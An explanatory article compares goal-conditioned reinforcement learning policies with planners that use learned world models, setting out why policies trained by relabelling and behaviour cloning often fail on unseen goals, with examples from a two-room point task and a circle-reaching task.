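# Reaching goals never seen in training: goal-conditioned policies compared with planning by learned world models

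## Policies that take a goal as input and planners that use a world model

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that observes an environment, acts in it and improves with experience. Most such agents learn one task, such as a single game or a single movement of a robot arm. A more useful agent would take its goal as an instruction at run time, even if that goal never appeared in training. Researchers build such agents in two main ways. One is to train a policy, a network that takes the current observation and a goal and outputs actions. The other is to train a world model, a network that predicts what follows from an action. Given a goal, a planner then chooses actions by trying out sequences of them in the model. Both designs can learn from the same recordings and do well on familiar goals, but their performance tends to differ on unfamiliar ones.

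### A point in two rooms

One small task is enough to define the terms. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods on a 64-by-64-pixel square, seen from above and divided into two rooms by a wall with a single door. A point starts at a random location and has 200 steps to get within 1.4 pixels of a random location in the other room. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this task to test newer world models.

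The state, s, is everything about the environment that affects what happens next. Here the wall and door don't move and the point has no momentum, so the state is just the point's position, although the agent sees it as an image. An action, a, is a displacement of up to 2.45 pixels in any direction. If an action would move the point through the wall, the point stops where it hits. A transition is one step, consisting of a state, an action and the next state. In this task, the same action from the same state always leads to the same next state. In general, the environment determines only a probability p(s′ | s, a) for each next state s′. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in a whole run, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on.

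A reward is a number attached to each step, and reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that makes the total reward as large as possible. Later rewards count for less, because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.98, a reward 30 steps away is multiplied by 0.55, and one 90 steps away, about the length of the trip from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, is multiplied by 0.16.

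### The goal as an input

An ordinary policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), also takes a goal g as input, and the set of possible values of g is its goal space. In the two rooms, a goal is another position. A goal can also specify only part of a state. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) treats a goal as a yes-or-no test on states, so a goal can require a box to be within a small tolerance of a given spot while leaving the position of the robot's arm open.

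The usual reward for reaching goals is as bare as it could be: r(s, g) = 1 if the state s meets the goal g, and 0 otherwise. The value function gives the discounted reward that a policy can expect to collect from a given state:

V(s, g) = E[ r(s₀, g) + γ r(s₁, g) + γ² r(s₂, g) + … ], starting from s₀ = s,

where E stands for the average over any chance in the policy or the environment. If the run ends on arrival and the point needs exactly k steps, this comes to γᵏ. Value is then a kind of distance in disguise, high near the goal and low far from it. (Andrychowicz and colleagues instead charge −1 for every step until the goal, which ranks direct and roundabout routes in the same order.) A close relative, Q(s, a, g), is the value of taking action a first. An agent with an accurate Q can act by picking the action that scores highest.

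Policies that take a goal as input predate deep learning. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, presented an algorithm for goals that change while the agent is running. It keeps a table of the expected number of steps to the goal for every combination of state, action and goal. Kaelbling's *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, a companion paper, explains that a step from s to s′ carries information about every goal, not just the one the agent was pursuing, so the algorithm can update the entries for all goals at once. With that change it needed about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning did. The drawback is the size of the table, since even a 64 by 64 grid with four possible moves requires 67 million entries.

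In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the table with a neural network that takes both s and g as input. The network can estimate values for pairs that were not in its training data, since nearby goals usually have similar values. How well this works depends on the goals. In a small grid world, they trained on a random half of the possible goals and got useful values for the other half. In a four-room maze, they trained only on goals in three rooms, and the resulting policy scored 24% in the fourth, on a scale where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is optimal. They presented this as a sign that extrapolation is feasible, which is fair, but the result is much weaker than the one in the grid world.

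### Relabelling

A reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else is hard to learn from, because a run that misses the goal receives only zeros. In Sobal and colleagues' data, a point moving in uniformly random directions spans only about 10 pixels over a whole trajectory, so it will seldom reach a distant target by chance. Relabelling, which Andrychowicz and colleagues popularised, addresses this by treating a state the trajectory did reach as if it had been the goal all along.

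Suppose the point starts at (10, 30), its goal is (50, 30) in the other room, and five moves of 2 pixels take it only as far as (16, 34).

| Step | State | Recorded action | Later states that can stand in as the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 30) | right | (12, 30), (14, 30), (14, 32), (16, 32), (16, 34) |
| 1 | (12, 30) | right | (14, 30), (14, 32), (16, 32), (16, 34) |
| 2 | (14, 30) | up | (14, 32), (16, 32), (16, 34) |
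| 3 | (14, 32) | right | (16, 32), (16, 34) |
| 4 | (16, 32) | up | (16, 34) |

Under the original goal, all five transitions earn 0. If the goal is changed to (16, 34), the last one earns 1. Each transition can also be paired with any other state reached later in the run, so this failed run contains 15 usable combinations of state, action and goal. *GCHR* (2025), a method for goal-conditioned learning, uses the same approach in general form. It defines the candidate goals at step t as φ(sₜ), φ(sₜ₊₁) and so on to the end of the run, where φ maps a state to the goal it satisfies.

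The swap is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the agent picks but not what those actions do. A move to the right from (12, 30) ends at (14, 30) whatever the agent was trying to reach. But the learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning that it can use experience produced by a different policy or by the same policy with a different goal.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested relabelling on a toy problem in which the agent flips one bit at a time until a row of bits matches a target. Standard Q-learning with a neural network solved rows of up to 13 bits without relabelling and 50 with it. On three tasks with a simulated robot arm (pushing a box, sliding a puck, and picking up and placing a box), their base algorithm solved none without relabelling and all three almost perfectly with it. Substitute goals worked best when they were later states from the same run, at four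 or eight per transition, and worst when they were states from anywhere in the training history.

Every substitute goal in the table lies further along the same trajectory as the state it is paired with. None lies in the second room, so this run gives the policy no example of what to do when the goal is (50, 30).

### Imitating the recorded action

Relabelled data can feed a value function, as in the work of Andrychowicz and colleagues, but there is a simpler use for them. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, start from the observation that any trajectory is a successful demonstration of how to reach the states it reached. So they train the policy to imitate. Given the state sₜ and a later state sₜ₊ₕ as the goal, the network should assign high probability to the action aₜ in the recording. This is goal-conditioned behaviour cloning.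 It needs neither rewards nor a value function, and its loss fits on one line:

L(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ, g = sₜ₊ₕ) ],

where θ stands for the weights of the network. Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, still use it in essentially this form.

The recorded action may be a poor way to reach the goal. For example, a point may wander for 80 steps and finish 5 pixels from where it began, and cloning then treats its first move as a way to reach that nearby spot. Ghosh and colleagues address this by also giving the policy the number of steps left, h, and requiring only that it be at the goal when time runs out, not that it get there quickly. The wandering move is acceptable by that standard. They also prove that, in a deterministic environment, good imitation implies nearly optimal goal-reaching if the policy that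 collected the data had full support (roughly, it left no action untried) and the imitation error is small for every state and every goal. The second condition is hard to meet, since training can reduce the error only on the goals it includes.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Ghosh and colleagues let their agent alternate between practice and imitation. Much of the later work removes the practice. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) defines offline goal-conditioned reinforcement learning as learning to reach any state from any other in as few steps as possible, using a fixed set of trajectories with no rewards or goal labels. Sobal and colleagues' standard dataset for the two rooms holds 3 million transitions in about 30,000 trajectories, of which roughly 35% pass through the door.

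The offline setting is useful for comparing policies with planners because both train on the same fixed dataset, so any difference in results has to come from what each extracts from the data. It also keeps unseen goals new, whereas an agent that can practise may collect experience of any goal it is failing at.

### World models

The same trajectories can train a network that has nothing to do with goals. The world model of Sobal and colleagues has two parts. An encoder h turns an observation into a list of numbers, the latent state z. A predictor f takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state:

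ẑ₀ = h(s₀), ẑₜ = f(ẑₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).

The hat marks a prediction. Applying f repeatedly to its own output gives a rollout, a forecast of where a sequence of actions leads. Training pulls each predicted ẑₜ towards h(sₜ), the encoding of the image recorded at that step. With this objective alone, the encoder could map every image to the same numbers, which would make every prediction perfect but the encodings useless. Sobal and colleagues prevent this by adding terms to the loss. Some force the encodings to vary, and another requires that the action be recoverable from two successive encodings.

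*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build one. For planning, the most important distinction is between generative and latent world models. A generative world model produces future observations, typically video frames; *Representation World Model* (2026) gives Genie and Cosmos as examples. A latent world model, such as that of Sobal and colleagues or the more recent LeWorldModel, predicts only the encodings of future observations.

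Some well-known systems fall between latent and pixel-based world models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common design, which it associates with the PlaNet and Dreamer family, that predicts in latent space and also has a decoder for turning latent states back into observations. *Representation World Model* classifies this family as latent, while *QQWorld* (2026) groups it with the models that reconstruct or generate pixels. For planning, a model works as a latent world model if it can roll forward from one latent state to the next without generating frames along the way, even if it has a decoder. Generative models don't always operate on raw pixels either. IRASim, one of the generative models that Nam and colleagues test, operates on compressed representations from a frozen image compressor.

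The main argument for latent prediction is that it takes less computation. A 64 by 64 colour image holds 12,288 numbers, while the latent representation that replaces it typically has 32 to 256, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). A planner may need many rollouts to choose an action, and the smaller representation reduces the computation at every step. However, an encoder can discard something that a later goal requires. The Shanghai team agrees that perfect pixels should not be the aim, but still values reconstruction as a way to find out what the compression has lost. Much of the recent evidence on planning comes from latent models. *QQWorld* lists ten visual-planning papers from 2025 and 2026 that predict in latent space without reconstruction. Their results may not carry over to video generators, so interpreting each experiment requires knowing which kind of model it used.

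An agent can use a world model without being a planner. Lawson and colleagues train a generative world model but use it only to create extra goals for behaviour cloning. At test time, their agent is an ordinary goal-conditioned policy.

### When the computing happens

At test time, a goal-conditioned policy takes the state and goal and outputs an action in a single pass through the network. It learns which actions lead where entirely during training, and the weights store the results. Training therefore fixes the policy's response to every goal in its goal space, right or wrong, before anyone specifies the test goal.

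A planner starts much of its work when it receives the goal. It scores predicted outcomes with a goal function, which in the two-room environment is the distance between the predicted latent states and the encoding of the goal image. A search procedure looks for the action sequence with the best score, and the agent carries out the first action and plans again. For a different task, Sobal and colleagues change only the goal function and keep the same encoder and predictor. The predictions still depend on training and can be wrong.

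Over a 200-step episode in the two-room environment, a goal-conditioned policy took 0.12 seconds (0.6 milliseconds per step) and the planner took 13.44 seconds (67 milliseconds per step). Where speed matters, Sobal and colleagues suggest training a policy to reproduce the planner's output, which would move the computation to before the goal arrives.

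## What makes a goal new

A claim of success on "unseen goals" can mean at least five different things, depending on what is unfamiliar about the goals, and a method that handles one kind may not help with another.

### Five senses of "new"

The mildest kind of novelty is an unseen pairing, in which the start and the goal both occur in the data but no trajectory visits the start and later the goal. Suppose one recording in the two-room task runs from the bottom left corner to the door, and another runs from the door to the top right corner. To travel from the first corner to the second, the agent has to stitch the two recordings together. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, distinguish exact stitching, where the recordings share a state at which the agent can switch from one to the other, from generalised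 stitching, where they share none and the agent has to find its own way from one to the other. Recordings rarely share an exact state outside small problems. In their test environment, where an agent carries boxes around a grid, three boxes on a 4 by 4 grid allow 560 arrangements, and eight boxes on a 5 by 5 grid allow more than a million.

A goal can also be farther away than any in training. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) suppose that a policy acts optimally whenever start and goal are less than some distance c apart, and ask whether it then acts optimally at any distance. They set aside states that training never covered. The mazes of Lawson and colleagues pose this problem, since the training trajectories cross at most four cells and some test goals lie on the far side. Such a goal always forms an unseen pairing with its start, because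 training contains no pair that far apart. Two points a few steps apart can also be an unseen pairing if they never shared a trajectory.

A goal in one of those uncovered states is new in a third sense, because it lies outside the range of the data. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, trained agents on trajectories and goals that lay mainly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10, then tested them on the full circle and on one of radius 20. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restricted a simulated robot arm's training goals to one quadrant of its workspace and tested it on all four. The arm performed worse than one trained on the whole workspace. About a quarter of the test goals lay in the training quadrant, so the average drop in performance probably understates the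 drop on the others.

The training data can also miss a state inside the region it covers. *Dueling World Models* (2026) describes a grid world where episodes ended as soon as the agent touched the goal, so none of the 200,000 transitions started from the goal cell. The trained encoder misplaced that cell by 10.5 cells, compared with about 0.005 for the others, and the planner never succeeded. Once the data-collecting policy could walk through the goal, the planner succeeded every time.

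An unseen combination is a new arrangement of familiar parts. In Push-T, one of the tasks that Nam and colleagues use, an agent must push a T-shaped block into a fixed pose. In one of their variants, the block starts near that pose and the agent must push it away towards a corner. The original recordings include all of these positions, angles and pushes, but seldom together.

Finally, the goal space may have no way to express the goal. If a policy accepts positions, then "keep away from this point" isn't a possible input, however much data the policy has seen. Even everyday goals can fit badly. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, point out that benchmarks often use the full state as the goal, so a request to put a cube somewhere also demands a particular arm pose, gripper state and velocity. They add a query q to the input, a row of zeros and ones that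 marks which coordinates count. A state s′ then meets the goal g if

(1/|q|) Σᵢ qᵢ (s′ᵢ − gᵢ)² ≤ ε,

where |q| is the number of ones and ε a tolerance. On manipulation tasks this raised average success from 24.5% to 55.0%, which gives an idea of how much an ill-fitting goal space can cost. But a query can only ask for a match on some coordinates. "Keep away" asks for a mismatch, and asks for it at every step instead of on arrival.

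Nam and colleagues' Avoid-T tests unseen combinations, with a goal that the goal space can express, although its name suggests a "keep away" goal. The agent has to reach a corner without touching the block. In the planning test, however, its goal is a state from 25 steps later in a recorded trajectory, and it succeeds if it and the block end up close enough to their places in that state. It can therefore touch the block lightly on the way and still succeed.

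### Marginal support, joint support and the gap

*Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) calls a test distribution out of support if it gives positive probability to some region where the training distribution gives none. This is stricter than "out of distribution", which covers any difference between the training and test distributions. Yang and colleagues apply the broader term to state-goal pairs, so by their definition even the same pairs in different proportions would count.

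To separate a new value from a new combination, Nam and colleagues describe the state by factors z₁, …, z_K, such as the agent's position, the block's position and the block's angle. Four sets then matter:

- The marginal support Zₖ contains every value that factor k takes anywhere in the training trajectories, and A contains every action.
- The joint support C contains every combination (z₁, …, z_K, a) that occurs together at some step.
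- The product C× = Z₁ × … × Z_K × A contains every combination that familiar values could form.
- The combinatorial gap, C× \ C, is the part of the product that the joint support leaves out.

For example, suppose a gripper and a cube can each be in any of ten places along a line, and the recordings always show the gripper in the same place as the cube or one place away. Leaving actions aside, the product has 100 combinations and the joint support has 28, so the gap has 72. A goal with the gripper at one end and the cube at the other falls in the gap, while a goal with the cube in an eleventh place falls outside the product.

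Nobody can list these sets when the data are continuous, so Nam and colleagues estimate them. For each factor, at least 99% of the test values must lie between the lowest and highest training values. At least 95% must also pass two checks of how typical they are, with thresholds that 99% of the training values meet. For the joint support, they fit a single density to the whole vector of state and action, which has 7 numbers in Push-T and 33 in a peg-insertion task, and count how many test vectors meet a similar threshold. The task is in the gap if every factor passes but few whole vectors do. A density estimate in 33 dimensions is rough, so the boundary is a matter of degree.

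How a goal is classified also depends on what counts as a factor. The missing goal cell in *Dueling World Models* is outside the support if its position is one factor, but in the gap if row and column are separate factors, because both are familiar. Netanyahu and colleagues change the factors by rewriting an input as a familiar anchor plus a difference. If the training goals lie between 0 and 10 on a line, a new goal at 14 can be written as 8 + 6. The position 8 and the difference 6 (from 3 to 9, say) are both familiar, so only their combination is new.

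Besides the rewriting, the guarantee requires enough coverage of other combinations and a correct answer that is a sum of products, each multiplying a number computed from the difference by one computed from the anchor. The difference must also be chosen to suit the task. In open space, the difference between the goal and the current position is enough to choose a direction, but it isn't enough when a wall is in the way. The encoding has to be suitable too, and *Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026) applies the idea to robot manipulation but doesn't yet extend it to goals given as images or language.

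The same sets describe the training data of both a policy and a world model. For a policy, an unseen pairing is a state and a goal that did not occur together in training. A world model has no goal input, so no pairing of start and goal can be new to it. A new goal affects the model's accuracy only through the states and actions on the way to that goal. If the goal is an image, it also affects the planner's score through the way the image is encoded.

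### Two ways to draw a test goal

For stitching, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, make the difference between training and test exact. They assume that several policies βₕ collected the data, where h stands for whatever set them apart, such as different tasks or different human operators. Since relabelled goals come from the same trajectory, the training goals for a state s that βₕ visited follow

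g ~ p(future state | s, βₕ).

For the test they mix the policies into one:

β(a | s) = Σₕ βₕ(a | s) p(h | s),

where p(h | s) is the probability that policy h was the one that arrived at s. The test goals come from the future of this mixture, g ~ p(future state | s, β).

The mixture visits each state as often as the original policies do on average, but it can differ from them in which pairs of states occur on the same trajectory. Ghugare and colleagues show this with an example of five states. One policy goes from state 2 to state 3 and then somewhere other than state 4, while another goes from state 3 to state 4. No trajectory from either policy contains state 2 and later state 4. The mixture, however, can reach state 3 from state 2 and then act like the second policy. If the two policies pass through state 3 equally often, the mixture goes on to state 4 half the time. A larger dataset from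 the same two policies would still not contain the pair (2, 4).

Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start and goal pairs tested in the maze datasets of D4RL, a standard collection for offline learning, were already in the training distribution. A method can therefore score well on these datasets without stitching together parts of different training trajectories.

Even a proper stitching test can end up testing how an agent handles unfamiliar states. In one of Bortkiewicz and colleagues' tasks, the agent learns to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of a board, then has to move them to the diagonal quarter. It could do this in two familiar stages, but it may move one box to the final quarter while the others are still in the intermediate one, an arrangement it never saw in training. Bortkiewicz and colleagues call a test open if its solutions are likely to leave the training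 states in this way, and closed if the agent can solve it entirely within them. An agent may fail an open test because of the unfamiliar states rather than an inability to stitch.

### New goals and new environments

In all five senses, the environment's dynamics, p(s′ | s, a), stay the same. Moving the door in the two-room task changes the dynamics but doesn't make the goal new. The route the agent learned now runs into a wall, even though it may have practised the same start and goal thousands of times.

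Much of the research on generalisation concerns new environments rather than new goals. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) focuses on agents that meet different environments at test time, and distinguishes this from meeting new states in the same environment. In Procgen, for example, an agent trains on 200 generated levels of a game and then plays levels from the full range. Other benchmarks change only what the agent sees, such as colours or the camera angle. The survey also lists variation in the reward function as a neglected setting, so "generalisation" in this literature can include new goals. It helps to separate new goals from new environments here because a correct world model stays correct when the goal changes, but a change to the environment, such as moving a door, can make it wrong.

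### Three hard cases

A goal image can be new even when the state it shows is familiar. If images depended only on the state, a familiar state would always give a familiar image, so a new image of a familiar state means that something outside the state has changed, such as the lighting. Both designs are exposed to this problem if they take goals as images. A planner whose goal is a set of coordinates avoids it for the goal, but not for its view of the current state. Nam and colleagues point out the converse problem that familiar factors in a new combination can produce an image unlike any in training, so the encoder may fail before the model predicts anything.

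Now suppose the goal is in the other room and no trajectory ever used the door. The start and goal are both familiar, so this is an unseen pairing, but stitching can't solve it because the data contain no crossing. Lawson and colleagues limit their stitching tasks to goals that the mixture of the data-collecting policies can reach, and that mixture never crosses either. A planner could still succeed, but only if its model predicts that the point can move through the doorway, even though the point stops in the recorded moves into the wall.

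The last case is a sentence with known words in a new order. For example, training includes "put the red block on the blue block", and the test asks for the blue block on the red one. Reading the new sentence correctly requires recombining known parts by known rules, which Kirk and colleagues, following earlier work on language, call systematicity. A sentence longer than any in training would test productivity instead. The arrangement of blocks may still be familiar from recordings with other wording, so the novelty of the sentence and the novelty of the state need to be checked separately. A planner has the same difficulty with the sentence, because some component has to turn it into a goal function.

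### What each design could handle in principle

| What is new | Goal-conditioned policy | Planner with a world model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing of start and goal | Possible if training carries information from one trajectory to another | Possible if the model is accurate along some route |
| Distance | Possible if short trips work everywhere and the policy's distance estimates fit together | Possible if long rollouts stay accurate or the planner works in stages |
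| Goal state outside the data | Only if built-in structure, such as a symmetry, extends to it | Only if the predictions and the encoding of the goal extend to it |
| Combination of factors | Only if the structure of the policy suits the task | Possible if the data cover the inputs that matter to each prediction |
| Goal outside the goal space | Not without a new kind of goal input and more training | Possible if a function of the predicted outcomes can express it |

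The planner's entry for combinations relies on an argument by Nam and colleagues that the next value of each factor may depend on only a few of the others. When the agent in Push-T moves through free space, its next position depends on its current position and its action, not on the angle of a distant block. So a combination can be new as a whole even when every input that matters is familiar. Contact makes more inputs matter, and the models they tested often failed on new combinations, particularly those involving contact.

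The last row shows the clearest difference. To keep a point away from a given place, a planner can penalize every predicted position within some radius of that place, without changing the model. The predictions must still include the point's position in a form the penalty function can use.

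## Why goal-conditioned policies fail on new goals

A goal-conditioned policy is a function fitted to examples, and on a new goal it has to choose an action where it had no example. It can still act sensibly, since networks often give sensible outputs between their training points. But the training objective doesn't ensure this, and the usual way of choosing training goals leaves out many of the state-goal pairs that matter in a test on new goals.

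### What the loss leaves open

The behaviour-cloning loss is an average over the states, actions and goals in the training data. A state-goal pair (s, g) that never occurs in the data doesn't affect the loss, so two policies can have the same loss and take opposite actions on that pair. If the policy were a table with a separate entry for every pair, training would leave the missing entries at their initial values. A network uses the same weights for all pairs, so fitting some of them changes its output on the rest. How that output changes depends on the architecture, the initial weights and the regularities the network happened to learn.

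Ghugare and colleagues demonstrated this in an environment with five states and two actions, up and right, where every episode ends after two actions. They tested whether a policy could get from state 1 to state 4, a pair that no training trajectory contained. They trained a Decision Transformer, which predicts an action from the goal and recent states and actions, with ten random seeds. Three of the ten networks succeeded. Those three had learned to go up from state 1 whatever the goal, while the other seven had learned to go right whenever the goal was state 4, whatever the state. Both rules fitted the training data. Ghugare and colleagues then made the data-collecting policies more random, so that the best action in state 1 depended on the goal. Always going up from state 1 no longer fitted the data, and all ten networks failed. In a seven-state version, the same change reduced the number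 of successful networks from ten to zero. Success on one unseen pair is therefore weak evidence that a policy can combine what it learned from different trajectories.

Whether sharing weights helps also depends on where the missing goals lie. Schaul and colleagues' universal value functions gave useful values for goals scattered among the training goals, but the policy scored only 24% when the missing goals filled a whole room of the four-room maze. The maze test was also easier than it sounds, because the network received the true values as training targets instead of having to learn them from rewards. Its training had also included states in the fourth room, though not as goals, and Schaul and colleagues relied on features common to states and goals to transfer what it had learned about them.

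Their tests with learned values again mostly used goals scattered among the training goals. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, where each of 150 pellets was a possible goal, they trained on 29 and predicted the values for five others, picked at random. The predicted value maps resembled those they had learned directly for the same five pellets, but they described the resulting play only as decent and gave no score. In a two-room grid world, a value function trained on rewards generalised well once training covered about a quarter of all state-goal pairs. Covering such a large share is feasible in a small grid, but not in a task with many objects.

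### Goals from the same trajectory

Relabelling multiplies the training pairs, but every goal it adds comes from later in the same trajectory as the state. *GOPlan* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) calls these intra-trajectory goals, and calls goals from other trajectories inter-trajectory goals. The data contain a demonstrated path from the state to each intra-trajectory goal but none to an inter-trajectory goal, which may be unreachable from that state.

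Relabelling pairs each state only with later states on the same trajectory, so it covers a small fraction of the possible pairs. The standard two-room dataset has about 30,000 trajectories of 100 steps, which gives about 150 million relabelled pairs. Pairing every state with every recorded state would give about 9 trillion, or about 60,000 times as many. With N trajectories of equal length, relabelling covers roughly 1/(2N) of the possible pairs, so the fraction shrinks as the dataset grows. This fraction exaggerates the problem, because many recorded states are nearly the same and the network can treat them alike. But if each trajectory stays in one part of the environment, adding more trajectories adds pairs within those parts and none between them.

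Relabelling also limits how distant the training goals are. A relabelled goal cannot lie beyond the end of its trajectory, and many methods sample nearer goals more often. If goals follow the discounted distribution that Ghugare and colleagues use in their analysis, with γ = 0.98, fewer than 2% of them are more than 200 steps ahead, however long the trajectory is.

To test the consequences, Ghugare and colleagues collected new data in the D4RL mazes, since the original datasets already contained most of the start-goal pairs used for testing. They used three maze layouts, each with a rolling ball and with a four-legged "ant". Each data-collecting policy moved between random points in its own region, and neighbouring regions overlapped only slightly. In the original data, the agent always moved right in the top corridor of the smallest maze, so a policy could copy it without using the goal.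 The random starts and goals removed this weakness. For testing, they chose two to six pairs per maze with the start in one region and the goal in another.

The Decision Transformer and RvS, a simpler fully connected network that also imitates recorded actions, had low but not always zero success on the unseen pairs. Training the Decision Transformer on ten times as much data, 10 million transitions, barely improved its average success in the ball mazes, and adding layers had no effect.

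Ghugare and colleagues reduced the failures by changing the goals in half of the training samples. They replaced each goal g with a later state from a trajectory that passed close to g, and kept the network and the loss the same. The success of RvS improved in five of the six mazes. Across ten environments, including some with images, the gain reached a factor of 2.5. Supplying some of the missing pairs reduced the failure, which is good evidence that their absence caused much of it. The method needs a way to tell which states are close, and plain distance can be misleading, because two points on opposite sides of a thin wall are close on the map but may be a long walk apart.

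Lawson and colleagues found the same problem in newer work. Before they added imagined goals to the training, goal-conditioned behaviour cloning averaged 31% success on navigation tasks that require stitching and 13% on manipulation tasks.

### Values for actions that nobody took

A method that learns values can train on goals from other trajectories. For a recorded step from s to s′ and any goal g, Q-learning moves its estimate towards

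Q(s, a, g) ← r(s′, g) + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′, g).

The recorded data only has to contain the individual steps, not a full path to g. If one trajectory leads from state 2 to state 3 and another from state 3 to state 4, the value of reaching state 4 can pass back to state 3 and then to state 2. In principle, the policy can then learn to reach state 4 from state 2, a pair that imitation never trains on.

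The problem is the maximum, which is taken over every possible action a′, including those that nobody took in s′. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0.5 and the network's estimates of them are off by up to 0.2 either way. The maximum returns the highest estimate, which will be close to 0.7. The update then passes this inflated value to the previous state, where another maximum can add to it. An agent that could practise would try the action and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point for goal-conditioned learning, where coverage depends on the state and goal together. An action may be common in a state when the goal is on the left but absent from the data when the goal is on the right.

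The standard remedy for overestimation is pessimism. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty, weighted by α, that lowers the value of actions the network rates highly but the data doesn't contain. This discourages the agent from pursuing rewards that don't exist, which often helps when the goal lies inside the data. When the goal lies outside the data, however, the agent may need the actions that the penalty discourages, so the α that works best for familiar goals may work poorly for new ones.

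### Ten trajectories on a semicircle

Yang and colleagues compared these effects in their circle task, where a point moves in an open plane by at most 1 along each axis per step. They trained agents mainly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10 and tested them on full circles of radius 10 and 20. The correct policy is to move along g − s, the vector from the current position to the goal, cut off at the maximum step. This rule holds everywhere, so an agent that learned it could reach any goal.

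One dataset has 10 clean expert trajectories, and the other two have 10 and 50 noisy ones. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five seeds.

| Method | Clean 10, radius 10 | Clean 10, radius 20 | Noisy 10, radius 10 | Noisy 10, radius 20 | Noisy 50, radius 10 | Noisy 50, radius 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, original goals | 67 | 45 | 29 | 6 | 57 | 10 |
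| Behaviour cloning, relabelled goals (GCSL) | 72 | 3 | 66 | 12 | 98 | 33 |
| Weighted cloning (WGCSL) | 82 | 40 | 94 | 53 | 96 | 81 |
| Value learning with relabelling (DDPG+HER) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 16 |
| Pessimistic value learning (CQL+HER) | 39 | 1 | 52 | 16 | 84 | 75 |

DDPG+HER trains a policy to choose the action with the highest estimated value, but nothing in the method keeps those estimates from getting too high. It failed completely on both small datasets, even though half of the radius-10 goals are on the side that training covered. Yang and colleagues attribute this to overestimated values, which led the agent to avoid the actions in the data and follow odd paths. Overestimation can therefore cause failure on familiar goals as well as new ones.

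CQL+HER did better, but after training on the clean data its paths stayed in the upper half of the plane. Yang and colleagues varied α from 0.01 to 5, and success at radius 20 never rose above 9%. With 50 noisy trajectories, which cover more of the plane, the same method reached 75%. Pessimism kept the agent close to its data, which mattered less when the data was more spread out.

The results of plain behaviour cloning on the clean data are evidence against the general claim that policies fail outside the support of their training data. Yang and colleagues conclude that it generalises well, which is true compared with the two value-based methods, but its absolute success rates are mixed. If the test goals are evenly spread, a success rate of 67% at radius 10 means the agent reached at least a third of the goals on the lower half. At radius 20, where all the goals are farther out than the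 training circle, it reached 45%. Training gave the network almost no information about these goals, so it must have extended something it learned on the upper half. It could do so because the correct rule is nearly linear and there are no obstacles. With a wall across the lower half, the same extension would be wrong, even though the training data would not change.

Training on 10 noisy trajectories instead of clean ones reduced behaviour cloning's success rates to 29% and 6%, because the network imitated the noise. Relabelling raised them to 66% and 12%, but on the clean data it had lowered success at radius 20 from 45% to 3%.

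WGCSL was the most consistent of the five. It imitates relabelled data but gives more weight to actions that turned out better than expected. The measure is the advantage,

A(s, a, g) = r(s, a, g) + γV(s′, g) − V(s, g),

which is positive if the action brought the agent closer to the goal than its usual behaviour would have. The values only rank actions that are in the data, so the method never has to trust an estimate for an action that nobody took when it chooses what to imitate.

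### A bound, and a method built on it

Yang and colleagues explain these results with a bound on how much worse a learned policy π can be than an ideal expert π_E. Let S be the distribution of state-goal pairs in training and T the distribution in the test. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss in value on the test pairs is at most

(2R_max / (1 − γ)²) × [ ε̂_S(π̂_E, π) + ε_S(π̂_E, π_E) + d₁(T, S) + √((log 2|Π| + log(1/δ)) / 2m) ],

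where R_max is the largest possible reward. The four terms in the brackets are:

- **Imitation error**, ε̂_S(π̂_E, π): how far the policy's action probabilities are from those of its model π̂_E on the training samples. The real expert isn't available, so π̂_E is a stand-in made by reweighting the recorded actions.
- **Expert gap**, ε_S(π̂_E, π_E): how far the stand-in is from the real expert. Noisy recordings make this larger, and weighting by advantage should make it smaller.
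- **Distribution shift**, d₁(T, S): twice the largest difference between the probabilities that training and test give to any set of state-goal pairs. It runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 2, when they don't overlap.
- **Sampling error**, the square root: this shrinks as the number of samples m grows, and it grows with |Π|, the number of policies the learner could choose from.

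The bound is too loose to guarantee anything about new goals. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.98, the value used in the experiments, it multiplies the bracketed expression by 5,000. No policy can fall short of the expert by more than 1/(1 − γ) = 50, so the bound is informative only if that expression is less than 0.01. If all the test pairs are outside the training data, the shift term alone is 2. The bound also doesn't account for how easily the correct rule extends, and imitation worked on the semicircle because the rule was easy to extend. The bound is more useful as a list of things to improve.

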